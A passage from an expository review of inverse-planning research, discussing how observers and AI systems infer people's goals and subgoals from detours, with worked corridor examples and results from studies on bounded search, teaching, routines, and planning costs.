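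The instructions defined what counted as efficient. Workers could pick up extra items only if this didn't lengthen their path. Anyone who knows this rule can conclude that a worker who makes a detour for an item needs it, and that an item collected without a detour may be an extra. Outside the experiment, observers have to guess such rules. The experiment shows that people can combine a known standard of efficiency with evidence from several trips, but not that they can discover the standard.

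The correlation also measures agreement between a model and a group of observers. The stimuli came from item lists the researchers wrote, so a correct answer existed, but the paths didn't come from an unknown worker with private reasons for stopping.

Nakahashi and colleagues then used the model to simulate a helper that learns the lists from earlier trips. The worker picks a destination and a list at random and sets off. The helper can fetch items only from the third row. It announces which item it will get, and the worker replans without that item. The score is the worker's total reward. With only a few earlier trips to learn from, a helper using the nonparametric model scored almost as well as one given the true lists. With the other models, the helper's score varied widely depending on which trips it had seen.

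The simulated worker always acted optimally, while the helper assumed β = 2 when interpreting the worker's current path. This mismatch was fairly harmless. At β = 2, a two-step detour is about 3,000 times less probable than the direct route, so the helper expected only rare random errors and saw none. Expecting errors that don't occur mostly slows an observer's inference, but errors of a kind it doesn't expect can lead it to a wrong conclusion. The simulation didn't include a worker who passed item 8 on every trip out of habit. The helper would have kept fetching that item for such a worker, even though nobody had ordered it.

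Nakahashi and colleagues point out a further limitation, which is that the worker in their model chooses between lists without considering how much effort each one takes. A person who can satisfy a customer with either of two lists will usually pick the shorter one, so choosing subgoals is itself partly planning.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

The softmax rule assumes that a person knows the value of each move and errs only by sometimes failing to choose the best one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, instead models errors as the result of limited planning. Its agent doesn't know the value of each move, because working it out would take too long. The agent searches for a while, settles on a partial plan, carries it out and then searches again.

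In more detail, the agent works as follows:

1. It draws a search budget at random, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops. With the settings in most of the experiments, the average is about 38.
2. It explores possible sequences of actions, favouring those with a low estimated total cost. The estimate adds the cost so far to a rough guess of the distance remaining. Some randomness in the search means that it doesn't always explore the most promising option.
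3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it selected.
4. It follows that plan exactly, and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As new actions arrive, the observer extends the plans and discards guesses that no longer fit. Unlike the softmax observer, it doesn't have to work out the best action in every state beforehand, which would be infeasible in the largest test problem, with about 10³⁰ states.

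One example takes place in a maze with locked doors, keys that work only once, and three gems. The agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind two doors. It picks up one key and sets off, then turns back for a second. An agent that plans only a short way ahead could easily do this. Under the softmax rule, either the steps back or the steps before them are a series of separate errors, and an observer that allows for many errors learns little from the turn. After the agent turned back, the softmax observer still gave the yellow gem a high probability, while people and the limited-search model had switched to the blue one.

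Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both models with the judgements of eight people on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for the limited-search model and 0.51 for the softmax model. This was a very small pilot study. The softmax model also had a fixed β of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

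The accuracy results are more mixed. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the limited-search model ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of the maze problems, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A softmax model designed to calculate all the action values in advance did no better than guessing, because the calculation never finished. When the researchers gave it the paths beforehand, it reached 80 per cent, and it also did better than the limited-search model at that stage in the other three types of problem. Much of the limited-search model's advantage in these tests therefore came from faster computation. The tests also favoured that model because the planner it assumed had generated the inefficient paths.

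A stronger test used paths from five people, who don't plan exactly as the model does. The limited-search model identified the right goal in 79 per cent of the maze problems and in 73 per cent of problems that involved spelling one of five words with blocks. Changing the simulated agents' planner affected accuracy in the maze, which rose to 90 per cent when the agents judged distances better than the model assumed and fell to 53 per cent when they gave up searching much sooner.

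If a model assumes limited search, a single mistake can be a poor plan that covers many steps. Suppose the corridor has a side passage that runs towards the exit for five squares and then ends in a wall. Someone who wants only to leave walks to the end of it and back. With the same costs as before and β = 1, each of the five steps into the passage favours a subgoal at its end by a factor of 55, or about 500 million for all five. But if the person plans only a few squares ahead, one poor plan can produce the whole detour. If one search in 20 produces that plan, the detour favours a subgoal by a factor of only 20.

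The model also predicts where mistakes will occur. In the maze, the agent ignores the walls when it estimates the remaining distance, so it is drawn into dead ends that point towards the goal, such as the side passage, but not into an alcove at right angles to the corridor. An observer could therefore treat a detour into the side passage as a probable planning error and an equally long detour into the alcove as a probable errand. The softmax rule does not distinguish the two, because it makes the probability of an error depend only on how much distance the error really adds.

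Getting a key would ordinarily count as an intermediate aim, but here it is part of the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the agent one final goal from a short list and use a search to find the steps towards it. They call this a limitation, since people also pursue hierarchies of goals. A goal in their system can combine several conditions, but in the maze each possible goal was a single gem, so the observer could explain fetching a key only as a step towards a gem.

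### Detours meant for an observer

The models described so far assume that the agent acts as if nobody were watching, but many demonstrations are given only because someone is. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, found that people teaching a task behave systematically differently from people just doing it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed this into a theory with two kinds of goals: instrumental goals, which concern the world (getting a shoe tied), and belief-directed goals, which concern what the observer comes to think (the observer learning how to tie it). A demonstrator with both kinds works out how an observer would interpret each possible action and takes that into account when planning.

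In their first experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow square worth 10 points. Some colours were safe, others deducted 2 points per step, and participants knew which were which. Half of the 58 participants simply did the task. The others were also told that a partner would watch their path, without seeing the points, and would then have to cross a different grid. The first group took efficient routes, while the second often went out of their way to step on safe tiles of several colours, which showed that those colours were harmless.

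An interest in the observer's beliefs helped explain these detours. When Ho and colleagues added it to the models they fitted to each participant, the fit improved greatly for people who were showing the task, but did not change significantly for those who were just doing it. The second experiment used tiles that sometimes carried the player over the next square. To show that these tiles worked well, demonstrators jumped over squares that would cost them points if the jump fell short. Taking that risk made sense only if they expected the observer to reason that nobody would try the jump without expecting it to work.

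An observer who ignores the possibility of teaching would have to attribute such behaviour to a taste for coloured tiles or to carelessness. In the corridor, someone showing a new colleague where the lockers are may step into the fourth alcove and come straight out again. They meant to reach the alcove, so it was a subgoal on that walk, but they want nothing from it and won't go there when they are alone. A helper who mistook the visit for an ordinary errand would wrongly expect them to go there on later walks.

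Ho and colleagues also apply their theory to an experiment by Butler and Markman. An experimenter who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. The experimenter either placed the block without comment or first said, "Look, watch this." Four-year-olds who had heard this later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks, even though those blocks weren't magnetic. In Ho and colleagues' model, an observer who assumes the experimenter is only tidying has to treat the placement as noise, while one who assumes the experimenter is teaching can explain it as a deliberate signal.

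In practice, it may not matter much if an observer doesn't realise that the demonstrator is teaching. When new participants watched the paths from the first experiment, seeing a teacher's path raised the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 50 per cent. Knowing that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised them by only 14 per cent, and in the second experiment knowing this made no measurable difference. But these observers only had to judge which colours were safe, or whether the jumping tiles were strong or weak. A teacher's detours would be most misleading if observers had to judge whether the demonstrator wanted to visit the tiles.

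### Robots, blocks and favours

Recent robotics work gives the planner more structure. *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, by Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, aims to teach a robot a household task from one to three demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intent as a short computer program that takes a scene description and returns goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A vision-language model, an AI system that handles images and text, proposes candidate programs. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if that program were the true intent.

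The score uses the softmax rule twice, each time with its own rationality parameter. One parameter governs the choice of strategy, such as whether to move a coaster before putting a mug on it, and the other governs the movements that carry out the strategy. If there were only a single β, someone who weaves down the corridor would force it to be low, which would also make a pointless visit to an alcove seem quite likely. Separate parameters let the observer conclude that the person weaves when walking but rarely chooses pointless errands.

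Zandonati and colleagues state that a detour is evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been best. Their system therefore generates alternative plans the demonstrator could have used and compares the observed plan with them. It also gives more weight to strategies that can succeed in many ways than to those that depend on one lucky movement, because people tend to avoid plans that leave no margin for error.

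The comparison depends on a cost function that the researchers choose. In their example, putting a mug straight down on a coaster looks more rational than pulling the coaster closer first, but they note that this could change if the cost function included the risk of spilling. In the version for two-dimensional test tasks, each additional operation, such as picking something up, added 80 units to the cost, and β for the choice of strategy was 0.05. With these values, one unnecessary operation made a strategy about 55 times less probable, before counting the distance moved. The researchers chose the values because they worked well in practice, without measuring how reluctant people are to pick things up.

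On a real robot arm, the method succeeded more often than systems in which a vision-language model guessed the task without checking the demonstration against a planner. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration and 28 points higher with three. This is good evidence that some model of rational planning helps, but it doesn't show which one is right, because the comparison systems didn't use any.

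Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the demonstrations rather than the planner. In one test task, the demonstrator moved the smallest object, which happened to be an orange triangle, to the middle. After one demonstration, the leading explanations were "the triangle", "all orange objects" and "the orange triangle". After three demonstrations with different objects, the correct explanation ranked first. New scenes can separate these explanations because each explanation predicts different behaviour.

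Like Nakahashi and colleagues' model, the system gives zero probability to any intent that the demonstration fails to fulfil. This is reasonable when someone is carefully showing a robot what to do, but it would be a poor assumption when people fail to do what they intend, for example by dropping the mug.

Other recent studies suggest that the costs that planners assign to actions also need to be more realistic. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent move coloured blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was trying to build, or which action it would take. GenEA, a new model of planning with a body, correlated with their judgements at 0.88, significantly better than a standard robot planner or a simple rule of thumb. Unlike in the warehouse experiment, one of the alternative models was also a planner, so this study tests planning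 assumptions more directly.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds social costs. The model that best matched people's judgements combined the value of a goal and the physical effort with costs that depended on the relationship between the people involved. Such costs can make a detour sensible. For example, someone may walk past a stranger who has plenty of milk and get some from a distant kitchen because they don't want to ask. An observer who counts only steps would have to look for a subgoal in the distant kitchen or conclude that the person had made a mistake.

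### The case for assuming rationality

The best defence of these models starts from the fact that people make the same assumption. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to take the most efficient route to its goal, even after an obstacle had changed that route. Adults' judgements follow the same principle closely enough for a simple formula to predict them. The assumption may also be roughly true for navigation, because people have a lot of practice at getting from one place to another, even if it is false for tasks such as pension planning.

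Ho and colleagues' experiments provide another reason to assume that actions are rational. People who want to be understood rely on this assumption to choose actions that others will interpret correctly. If everyone interprets an unexplained detour as deliberate, a teacher can use one as a signal. In such cases the assumption is reliable partly because people share it. A robot that learned from human teachers without it would miss much of what they were trying to convey.

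This defence is strong for deliberate demonstrations, but much weaker for someone walking down a corridor alone. That person isn't adjusting their behaviour to anyone's expectations, and observers who all reason in the same way may miss their habits and false beliefs. Baker and colleagues themselves compare the assumption of rationality to intuitive physics. Many people believe that a ball leaving a curved tube will continue to curve, so a model that perfectly predicted their answers would be right about what people believe but wrong about how the ball moves.

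People may understand each other by applying a theory of rational action or by imagining what they would do themselves. Baker and colleagues' models fit either account, and which is correct is an open question. The answer affects how far to trust the result, because someone who imagines what they would do will tend to be right about people who plan as they do, including those who share their shortcuts, and wrong about people who plan differently. Baker and colleagues propose measuring how observers plan their own routes and testing whether this predicts how they interpret the routes of others.

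The most direct evidence about accuracy comes from people whose goals the researchers knew, such as the five people in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' study and the demonstrators who taught Zandonati and colleagues' robot. In both studies, methods that assumed a roughly rational planner recovered the right goal or task much more often than chance. But these people were trying to complete tasks defined by the experiment. Neither study included people with a known habit of making a pointless stop, so neither measured how often the method would mistake such a stop for a subgoal.

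## What if the hierarchy lies in the planning and not in the goals?

In the models of Nakahashi and colleagues, a person stops somewhere because the task requires it. Cundy and Filan contrast this with their own model, in which the task has no parts and the person divides it up only because familiar routes make planning easier. They add that such a person may end up on the best route their shortcuts allow, which may not be the best route overall. For example, someone who always drives home past the office may do so because they know that route, not because they want anything at the office.

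### Choosing among familiar routes

The person in this model has a set of options, ω, which includes every single step as well as longer routines such as "drive to the office". They choose among them by the softmax rule:

P(o|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,o))

Q(s,o) is the value of carrying out option o from state s and then continuing to choose in the same imperfect way. In the earlier corridor calculations, Q was the value if the person took the best actions from then on. Here a person who often makes mistakes expects to keep making them, so a well-practised routine is worth more to them than the same steps chosen one at a time.

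The observer sees the steps but not the options. Four moves north may be four separate choices or one decision to drive to a landmark, so the observer adds up every sequence of options, oᵢ, that could have produced the path:

P(path|R) = Σᵢ P(path|oᵢ) P(oᵢ|R)

The algorithm builds these sequences from the start of the path. At each state, it finds every option that could have produced the next stretch and adds it to each sequence that explains the path so far. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function.

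Suppose the person in the corridor has a routine of walking to the exit by way of the fourth alcove, which they can start only on the first square. If they want only to leave, a walk with one visit to that alcove has two possible sources. They may have chosen the routine, or they may have chosen every step separately and slipped once. With the same costs as before, the probabilities are:

| β | Routine | Slip | Factor favouring a subgoal | Same factor if the person has no routine |
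|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 1% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 9% | 2% | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1,500 | 3,000 |

At β = 0.3, the routine takes 4 more steps than a perfect walk but saves the person about 7 that they would expect to lose to slips. Using it is therefore sensible, and the visit is little evidence of a subgoal. At β = 2, the person would walk almost perfectly without the routine, so they have little reason to use it, and the observer infers an errand much as before. The routine can therefore explain the detour only if the person is bad enough at planning single steps.

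The routine also differs somewhat from a habit, because the person chooses afresh on every walk. At β = 0.8, each further visit therefore multiplies the odds of a subgoal by 8 again, and ten identical walks favour an errand by about a billion to one. To represent someone who turns in every day for no reason, the observer needs either a low β or a model like Laidlaw and Dragan's, in which one choice determines many walks.

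### A taxi driver's shortcuts

Cundy and Filan tested the method on a simulated taxi driver who picks up and delivers passengers on a grid of 25 squares. Each move costs 1 and a delivery earns 20, but up to five squares are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them. The observer knows everything except which squares are free. There are 68,406 possibilities. (The published figure of 6.7 million counts the same squares in a different order as a different reward.)

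The driver's routines are useful but not ideal. In one example, the driver works next to a landmark and finds it easiest to get there by driving to work and then going one square west. An observer who doesn't know about the routine has to attribute the detour to slips or to free squares along the way. When the observer knew the driver's routines, the method kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as more trips were observed. Under a flat model, which allows only single steps, that probability fell steadily.

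In the harder test, the hierarchical method was not given the routines. After five trips, it assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat model assigned it less than 0.03. This result shows that an observer can sometimes infer a person's routines and wants together.

However, the observer was given a lot of information about the driver. The probabilities of 0.55 and 0.03 apply when the observer assumes the driver's true β, which was 0.8. As the corridor example shows, a different β would change how readily a detour counts as a shortcut. The observer also knew that the driver had at most three routines, that each followed the best route to a fixed destination, and that the destination was one of 16 squares near the landmarks. That leaves 697 possible sets of routines. Without these limits, a grid of 25 squares with four directions allows about 10¹⁵ fixed rules of movement,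 any of which could be a routine. The driver also chose by the softmax rule among routines of the kind the observer assumed, so the test doesn't show what happens when a driver has routines of another kind.

The inference can also be hard to compute, because the number of option sequences that fit a path can grow exponentially with the number of possible destinations. Discarding improbable sequences would help, but Cundy and Filan warn that this requires great confidence in the model of the person, since a wrong model could lead to discarding the true sequence.

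*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids planning during inference and recovers a separate reward function for each option. This moves the hierarchy partway back into the goals, since each option now has its own goal.

### Hubs in Wikipedia

Cundy and Filan also applied their model to thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The model's player could choose single links or options such as "go to the page on Europe". These options led to the pages that appeared most often in half of the games, and Cundy and Filan tested the model on the other half.

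The model fitted best with about 150 such options, a β of 0.4 for choosing among options and links, and a β of 3 for carrying an option out. With a penalty of 1 per click, one wasted click makes a choice about 1.5 times less likely when the player is choosing among options and links, and about 20 times less likely when the player is carrying an option out. Cundy and Filan find this plausible, because a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well and the rest hardly at all.

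Given a player's clicks so far, each model had to choose which of two pages was the player's target. The other was a random page equally far from the player's current page. Guessing would be right half the time. The flat model was right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the hierarchical model 66 per cent. The hierarchical model did about as well as an earlier method that compared the pages' texts, but worse than the best method that used hand-designed features.

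The advantage of this test over the corridor is that we know what the players were supposed to want. They get no extra points for visiting "United States", so if they tend to pass through it, the reason is how they look for a route. But the gain of four percentage points doesn't show that they planned to go there. Popular pages have many links in and out, and a player who simply clicked on the most general topic in sight would pass through the same pages. Cundy and Filan didn't compare their model with a simple preference for popular pages. They also left out every game in which a player clicked "back", though those games would have been especially informative about failed plans. The figure of 150 is the number of options that suited all players together, and any individual player may have had fewer options or different ones.

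### Detours left over from earlier journeys

An experiment that changed people's shortcuts but not their goal gives better evidence that planning alone can produce a detour. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, propose that people group places into clusters, plan a route from cluster to cluster, and only then work out the steps inside the cluster they are in. Such a planner considers only one crossing between any two neighbouring clusters, so it has much less to work out but sometimes misses a shorter route.

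Their model infers how the planner mentally groups places into clusters. Its prior is a Chinese restaurant process, which Michini and How put on a demonstrator's subgoals. Places tend to share a cluster if there are many connections between them or if the person has often travelled from one to the other.

In the first experiment, 87 people learned a virtual subway with ten stations by making 80 journeys. Most of these ran between the same few pairs of stations, which should have led people to form three clusters. The participants then had to travel between two stations by either of two equally long routes, one of which crossed one boundary between clusters while the other crossed two. Fifty-eight of the 87 set off along the route with one boundary. Their regular journeys had never started from or passed through the station where this trip began, so they were not repeating a practised move.

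In the second experiment, the researchers removed a station so that the route with more boundaries became the shorter one. After similar training, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route. Another 87 people, who had made only random journeys, showed no significant preference for either direction.

A softmax observer can't explain this majority as error, because the shorter route is more probable at any positive β. The observer would have to conclude that most of these people wanted something along the longer route. In fact they had one assigned destination and a fixed fee, so a detour gained them nothing and made the experiment longer.

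The researchers stopped each test journey after the first move, so they don't know how many people would have turned round. A participant who misremembered the map might also have thought the longer route was shorter. Tomov and colleagues addressed this by repeating both experiments with the whole map in view, and found the same effects.

This result is useful for inferring subgoals because an observer who knew where these people had travelled before could have predicted the detour most of them took, without assuming that they wanted anything along the way.

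### The cost of working out a route

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general reason why people plan in stages. In its example, someone wants to get from work to the post office but doesn't know the way. It may be easier to think of a café they know and plan the route from there, because this shortens the planning even if the walk is no shorter.

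The theory has three levels. At the lowest, a search algorithm looks for a path from state s to a waypoint z. The reward for this stage, R(s,z), is minus the expected length of the path plus the expected time spent searching. At the middle level, the planner picks the best sequence of waypoints from a set Z on the way to the final goal g:

V(s) = max over z in Z or z = g of [R(s,z) + V(z)]

At the top level, the person picks the set Z with the highest average V over all the journeys they may have to make. They reuse the same waypoints across many journeys, so a central station is a better choice than a friend's house on the edge of town.

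Everything depends on the search algorithm. Suppose four corridors, each eight squares long, meet at a junction, and the exit is the last square of one of them. The person stands at the junction with a plan of the building but no sense of direction, so they have to trace routes in their head. Breadth-first search looks at every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. Iterative deepening follows one route at a time up to a limit, and starts again with a higher limit whenever it fails. It repeats a lot of work but has to remember only the current route. A random walk wanders from square to square until it happens to arrive. The table gives the average number of squares each method looks at (for the random walk, the number of moves), depending on where on the way to the exit the person places a waypoint:

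| Waypoint | Breadth-first search | Iterative deepening | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 140 | 448 |
| Square 2 | 27 | 72 | 448 |
| Square 3 | 25 | 59 | 448 |
| Square 4 | 24 | 60 | 448 |
| Square 5 | 26 | 71 | 448 |

Breadth-first search does best with a waypoint on square 4, and iterative deepening does best with one on square 3, by a narrow margin. The random walk gains nothing from a waypoint on any of these squares, because it has to pass through all of them anyway. A waypoint in one of the three blind corridors makes every method slower. The path to the exit is the same in every row, so an observer who sees only that path can't tell which waypoint, if any, the person used.

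The choice of algorithm can matter much more than this. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, also covers A*, a search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance. On an open grid, one waypoint reduced the number of squares searched from 49 to 26 with breadth-first search and from 28 to 13 with A*. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks without putting a larger one on a smaller one, the best waypoints depended on the algorithm. With breadth-first search, the best three were a bottleneck (a position that connects two otherwise separate regions of the puzzle) and two positions close to it. With A*, they were three bottlenecks far apart.

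### Which waypoints do people name?

An older theory leaves out the search algorithm. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) define the best division of a task as the one that allows the shortest description of the solutions to all the problems a person may face. They prove that this division also minimises the typical number of attempts needed to find a solution by trial and error. When the task is to navigate a map, the best division usually splits the map at its bottlenecks.

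People notice bottlenecks. Without seeing a map, forty students learned which places in a small town were next to each other, and then chose a site for a bus stop. They picked the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance. In the Tower of Hanoi, when two solutions were equally long, 17 of 35 people mostly took the one that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and 7 mostly took the other.

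The bus-stop result is awkward for the theory that people choose subgoals to reduce the computation planning takes. Correa and colleagues found in their earlier study that no single waypoint reduces the computation breadth-first search needs in that town, so the theory predicts that people would use none. They suggest that choosing a good site for a bus stop may differ from choosing a waypoint for one's own plans. They may well be right, in which case people's answers about useful places do not always reflect how they plan.

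In their 2023 study, Correa and colleagues compared the theories on a much larger scale. They drew 30 maps at random from 1,676 suitable ones, each with eight locations, and analysed the answers of 806 people. Every participant learned one map by making 60 journeys. The locations appeared in a random order around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance on the map. Participants then answered two kinds of question about ten journeys. For the implicit question, they planned a route and named a place they would visit along the way. For the explicit question, they said which location they would set as a subgoal, if any.

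The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic (higher is better). The last row is a rule of thumb, betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations.

| Theory | Explicit question | Implicit question |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 |
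| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 |
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 |

The theory that people choose waypoints to reduce the thinking they have to do does better than both rival theories if it assumes iterative deepening, but far worse than either if it assumes a random walk. The rule of thumb does better still. Across all 11,117 connected maps with eight locations, it picks out much the same places as the iterative-deepening version, so people may use something like it as an easier substitute for the full calculation. They probably don't apply the rule exactly, since that would require finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations.

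The evidence that these waypoints guide movement is weaker. When participants had taken one of several equally short paths and later named a subgoal for the same journey, their path had passed through that location in 75.4 per cent of cases. Choosing at random among the shortest paths would have given 70.5 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Some minutes passed between the journey and the question, which may have weakened the link. Even so, an observer who saw only the paths would learn little about the waypoints these people said they used.

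The participants had also seen the message "It might be helpful to set subgoals" during their journeys. Correa and colleagues think the message is more likely to have affected whether people planned in stages than which stages they chose. They also say that their experiment reveals little about the search algorithm people use, because most of the search happens in people's heads before they move.

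### Later tests

A preference for central places can arise without planning in stages. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest paths on the same 30 maps, without any mention of subgoals. When several paths were equally short, the training examples included each equally often, but the networks came to produce the paths through central locations more often than chance. Networks trained on random walks showed no such preference.

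One type of network filled in the locations on a path in any order, so the researchers could treat the first location it filled in as its subgoal. The networks produced the kinds of paths people prefer, but these subgoals did not match the ones people choose. An observer who saw only the paths could easily have credited the networks with a hierarchy of plans. An observer might make the same mistake about a person who has simply had a lot of practice getting around a building.

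Eye movements can reveal how people plan a route before they start moving. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) had 34 people study a map in virtual reality for 15 seconds before steering a boat through the landscape to find two goals. At first their gaze jumped widely across the map. Later the jumps became shorter, their eyes rested longer on each spot, and their gaze moved closer to the route they would take. This is roughly what we would expect if people settle the outline of a route first and the details afterwards.

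The best single predictor of where people looked was how much blocking or opening each square would change the distances to the goals across the whole map. This supports the idea that bottlenecks matter in planning. However, a similar measure that considered only the distance from the starting point was among the worse predictors, and people planning one step at a time would also need to look closely at a narrow gap. The study makes planning in stages more plausible for this task, but it doesn't identify the algorithm people use.

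### A planner that could turn out to be wrong

These theories still require assumptions about the planner. An observer who uses the theory of planning costs has to assume a search algorithm, a set of journeys the person expects to make, and a relative weight for thinking and walking. Correa and colleagues weight one unit of search the same as one step, which is convenient but has no particular support. Someone in a hurry and someone out for a stroll presumably weigh the two differently, and would accept different detours to save the same amount of thought.

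The theories replace an arbitrary assumption with one that behaviour can contradict. The observer built a visit to the fourth alcove into the planner to match the walk, and could just as easily have built in a visit to any other alcove. Under the theory of planning effort, the observer has to derive the waypoints from the map and the expected journeys before anyone has walked. No alcove would be among them, because with the search methods above, a dead end lengthens both the search and the walk. The remaining explanations for the visit are an errand, a slip, a false belief or a habit that began for some other reason.

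The theory is least helpful at places like the café, because central locations make good waypoints for planning and are also where people put cafés, shops and noticeboards. The person may have gone there for coffee, to simplify the route, or both. An observer can try to distinguish these explanations by giving the person clear directions to the post office. The person should then stop going out of their way to pass the café if it only made the route easier to work out, but should still go if they wanted coffee.

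In the experiments, the researchers assigned the goals and could assume that participants adopted them, so they could study the planner separately from the goals. An observer who applies the results to a stranger cannot be sure what the stranger's goals are, and also has to assume that people plan their own errands much as they plan journeys between eight icons on a screen.

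## Can the planner be learned too, and what does a wrong one cost?

An observer can learn someone's planner and goals together only by adding an assumption that can't be derived from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both from behaviour alone, and Cundy and Filan could infer a taxi driver's routines along with the rewards only because the observer already knew a lot about both. Other methods make different assumptions. When these are wrong, the effect ranges from none to a completely mistaken goal.

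### Learning a planner from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly assumes that the student overvalues the near future might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

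Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner so that they would not have to choose a bias in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. An observer who knows the rewards can adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrations, and one who knows the planner can keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which the person wants the opposite, so Shah and colleagues add one of two further assumptions:

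- **Known rewards.** The observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, trains the network on those, and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- **A near-optimal start.** The observer first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose their actions with random noise. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum:

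| Planner network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained to plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Trained to follow the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal start, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Adjusted without a near-optimal start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped, but the last row shows that the benefit depended heavily on the added assumption. Without the near-optimal start, the network inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better, so choosing a network by its predictions would have meant choosing the one with worse rewards. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had the near-optimal start.

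A neural network is also an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the score for a perfect demonstrator rose from under 90 per cent to 98 per cent. The calculation scored between 87 and 99 per cent for the biased demonstrators who acted without noise, even though it ignored their biases. It scored only 9 per cent for a demonstrator who followed the softmax rule.

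The high scores for biased demonstrators are only limited evidence that a method infers subgoals correctly. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning works well when the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because a helper can then collect nearly all the reward by going there and staying. A method could therefore misinterpret every stop the demonstrator makes on the way and still score well.

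In the corridor, a fire drill is a task with a known reward, since everyone wants only to leave. Suppose an observer watches a person in eight drills, starting out unsure how careful the person is, as in the earlier averaging over β. If the person never strays into an alcove, a visit on an ordinary day favours a subgoal by a factor of 82. If they stray four times, the factor is only 16. Prior odds of 1 to 20 become about 4 to 1 for a subgoal in the first case and slightly against one in the second. This works only if people plan in a drill as they do on other days. Someone who habitually turns in at the fourth alcove may well not do so when an alarm is ringing, and the observer would then mistake the habit for an errand with more confidence than before the drills.

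### Learning how carefully someone plans

A less ambitious approach is to fix the form of the planner and learn only one number, the agent's rationality parameter β. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to tests based on what infants expect of other agents. In each test, the observer watches an agent in eight short scenes and then judges whether its behaviour in a ninth is plausible. The model starts with priors over β and over which objects the agent prefers, and updates both from scene to scene. It therefore rates an indirect walk in the ninth scene as implausible if the first eight walks were direct, but not if they were erratic.

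In the tests with an irrational agent, the model rated the plausible ending above the implausible one 97 per cent of the time, compared with between 50 and 74 per cent for three neural networks. This is good evidence that an observer can learn how efficient someone is from a few examples, but the model's task was easier than inferring subgoals. Its agents' goals were always objects in the scene, so an indirect path could only mean a low β. If the model had also allowed for hidden errands, eight indirect walks could have meant either carelessness or eight errands. Because it doesn't allow for them, it would presumably classify a busy person as careless and then discount their later errands too.

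In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how far an agent searches before it acts. In their opening example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the orange star is harder to find, though no further away. A limited search can explain the switch, but the softmax rule can't, because neither star's value has changed. The inference takes little computation, because a search 20 steps deep includes every shallower search.

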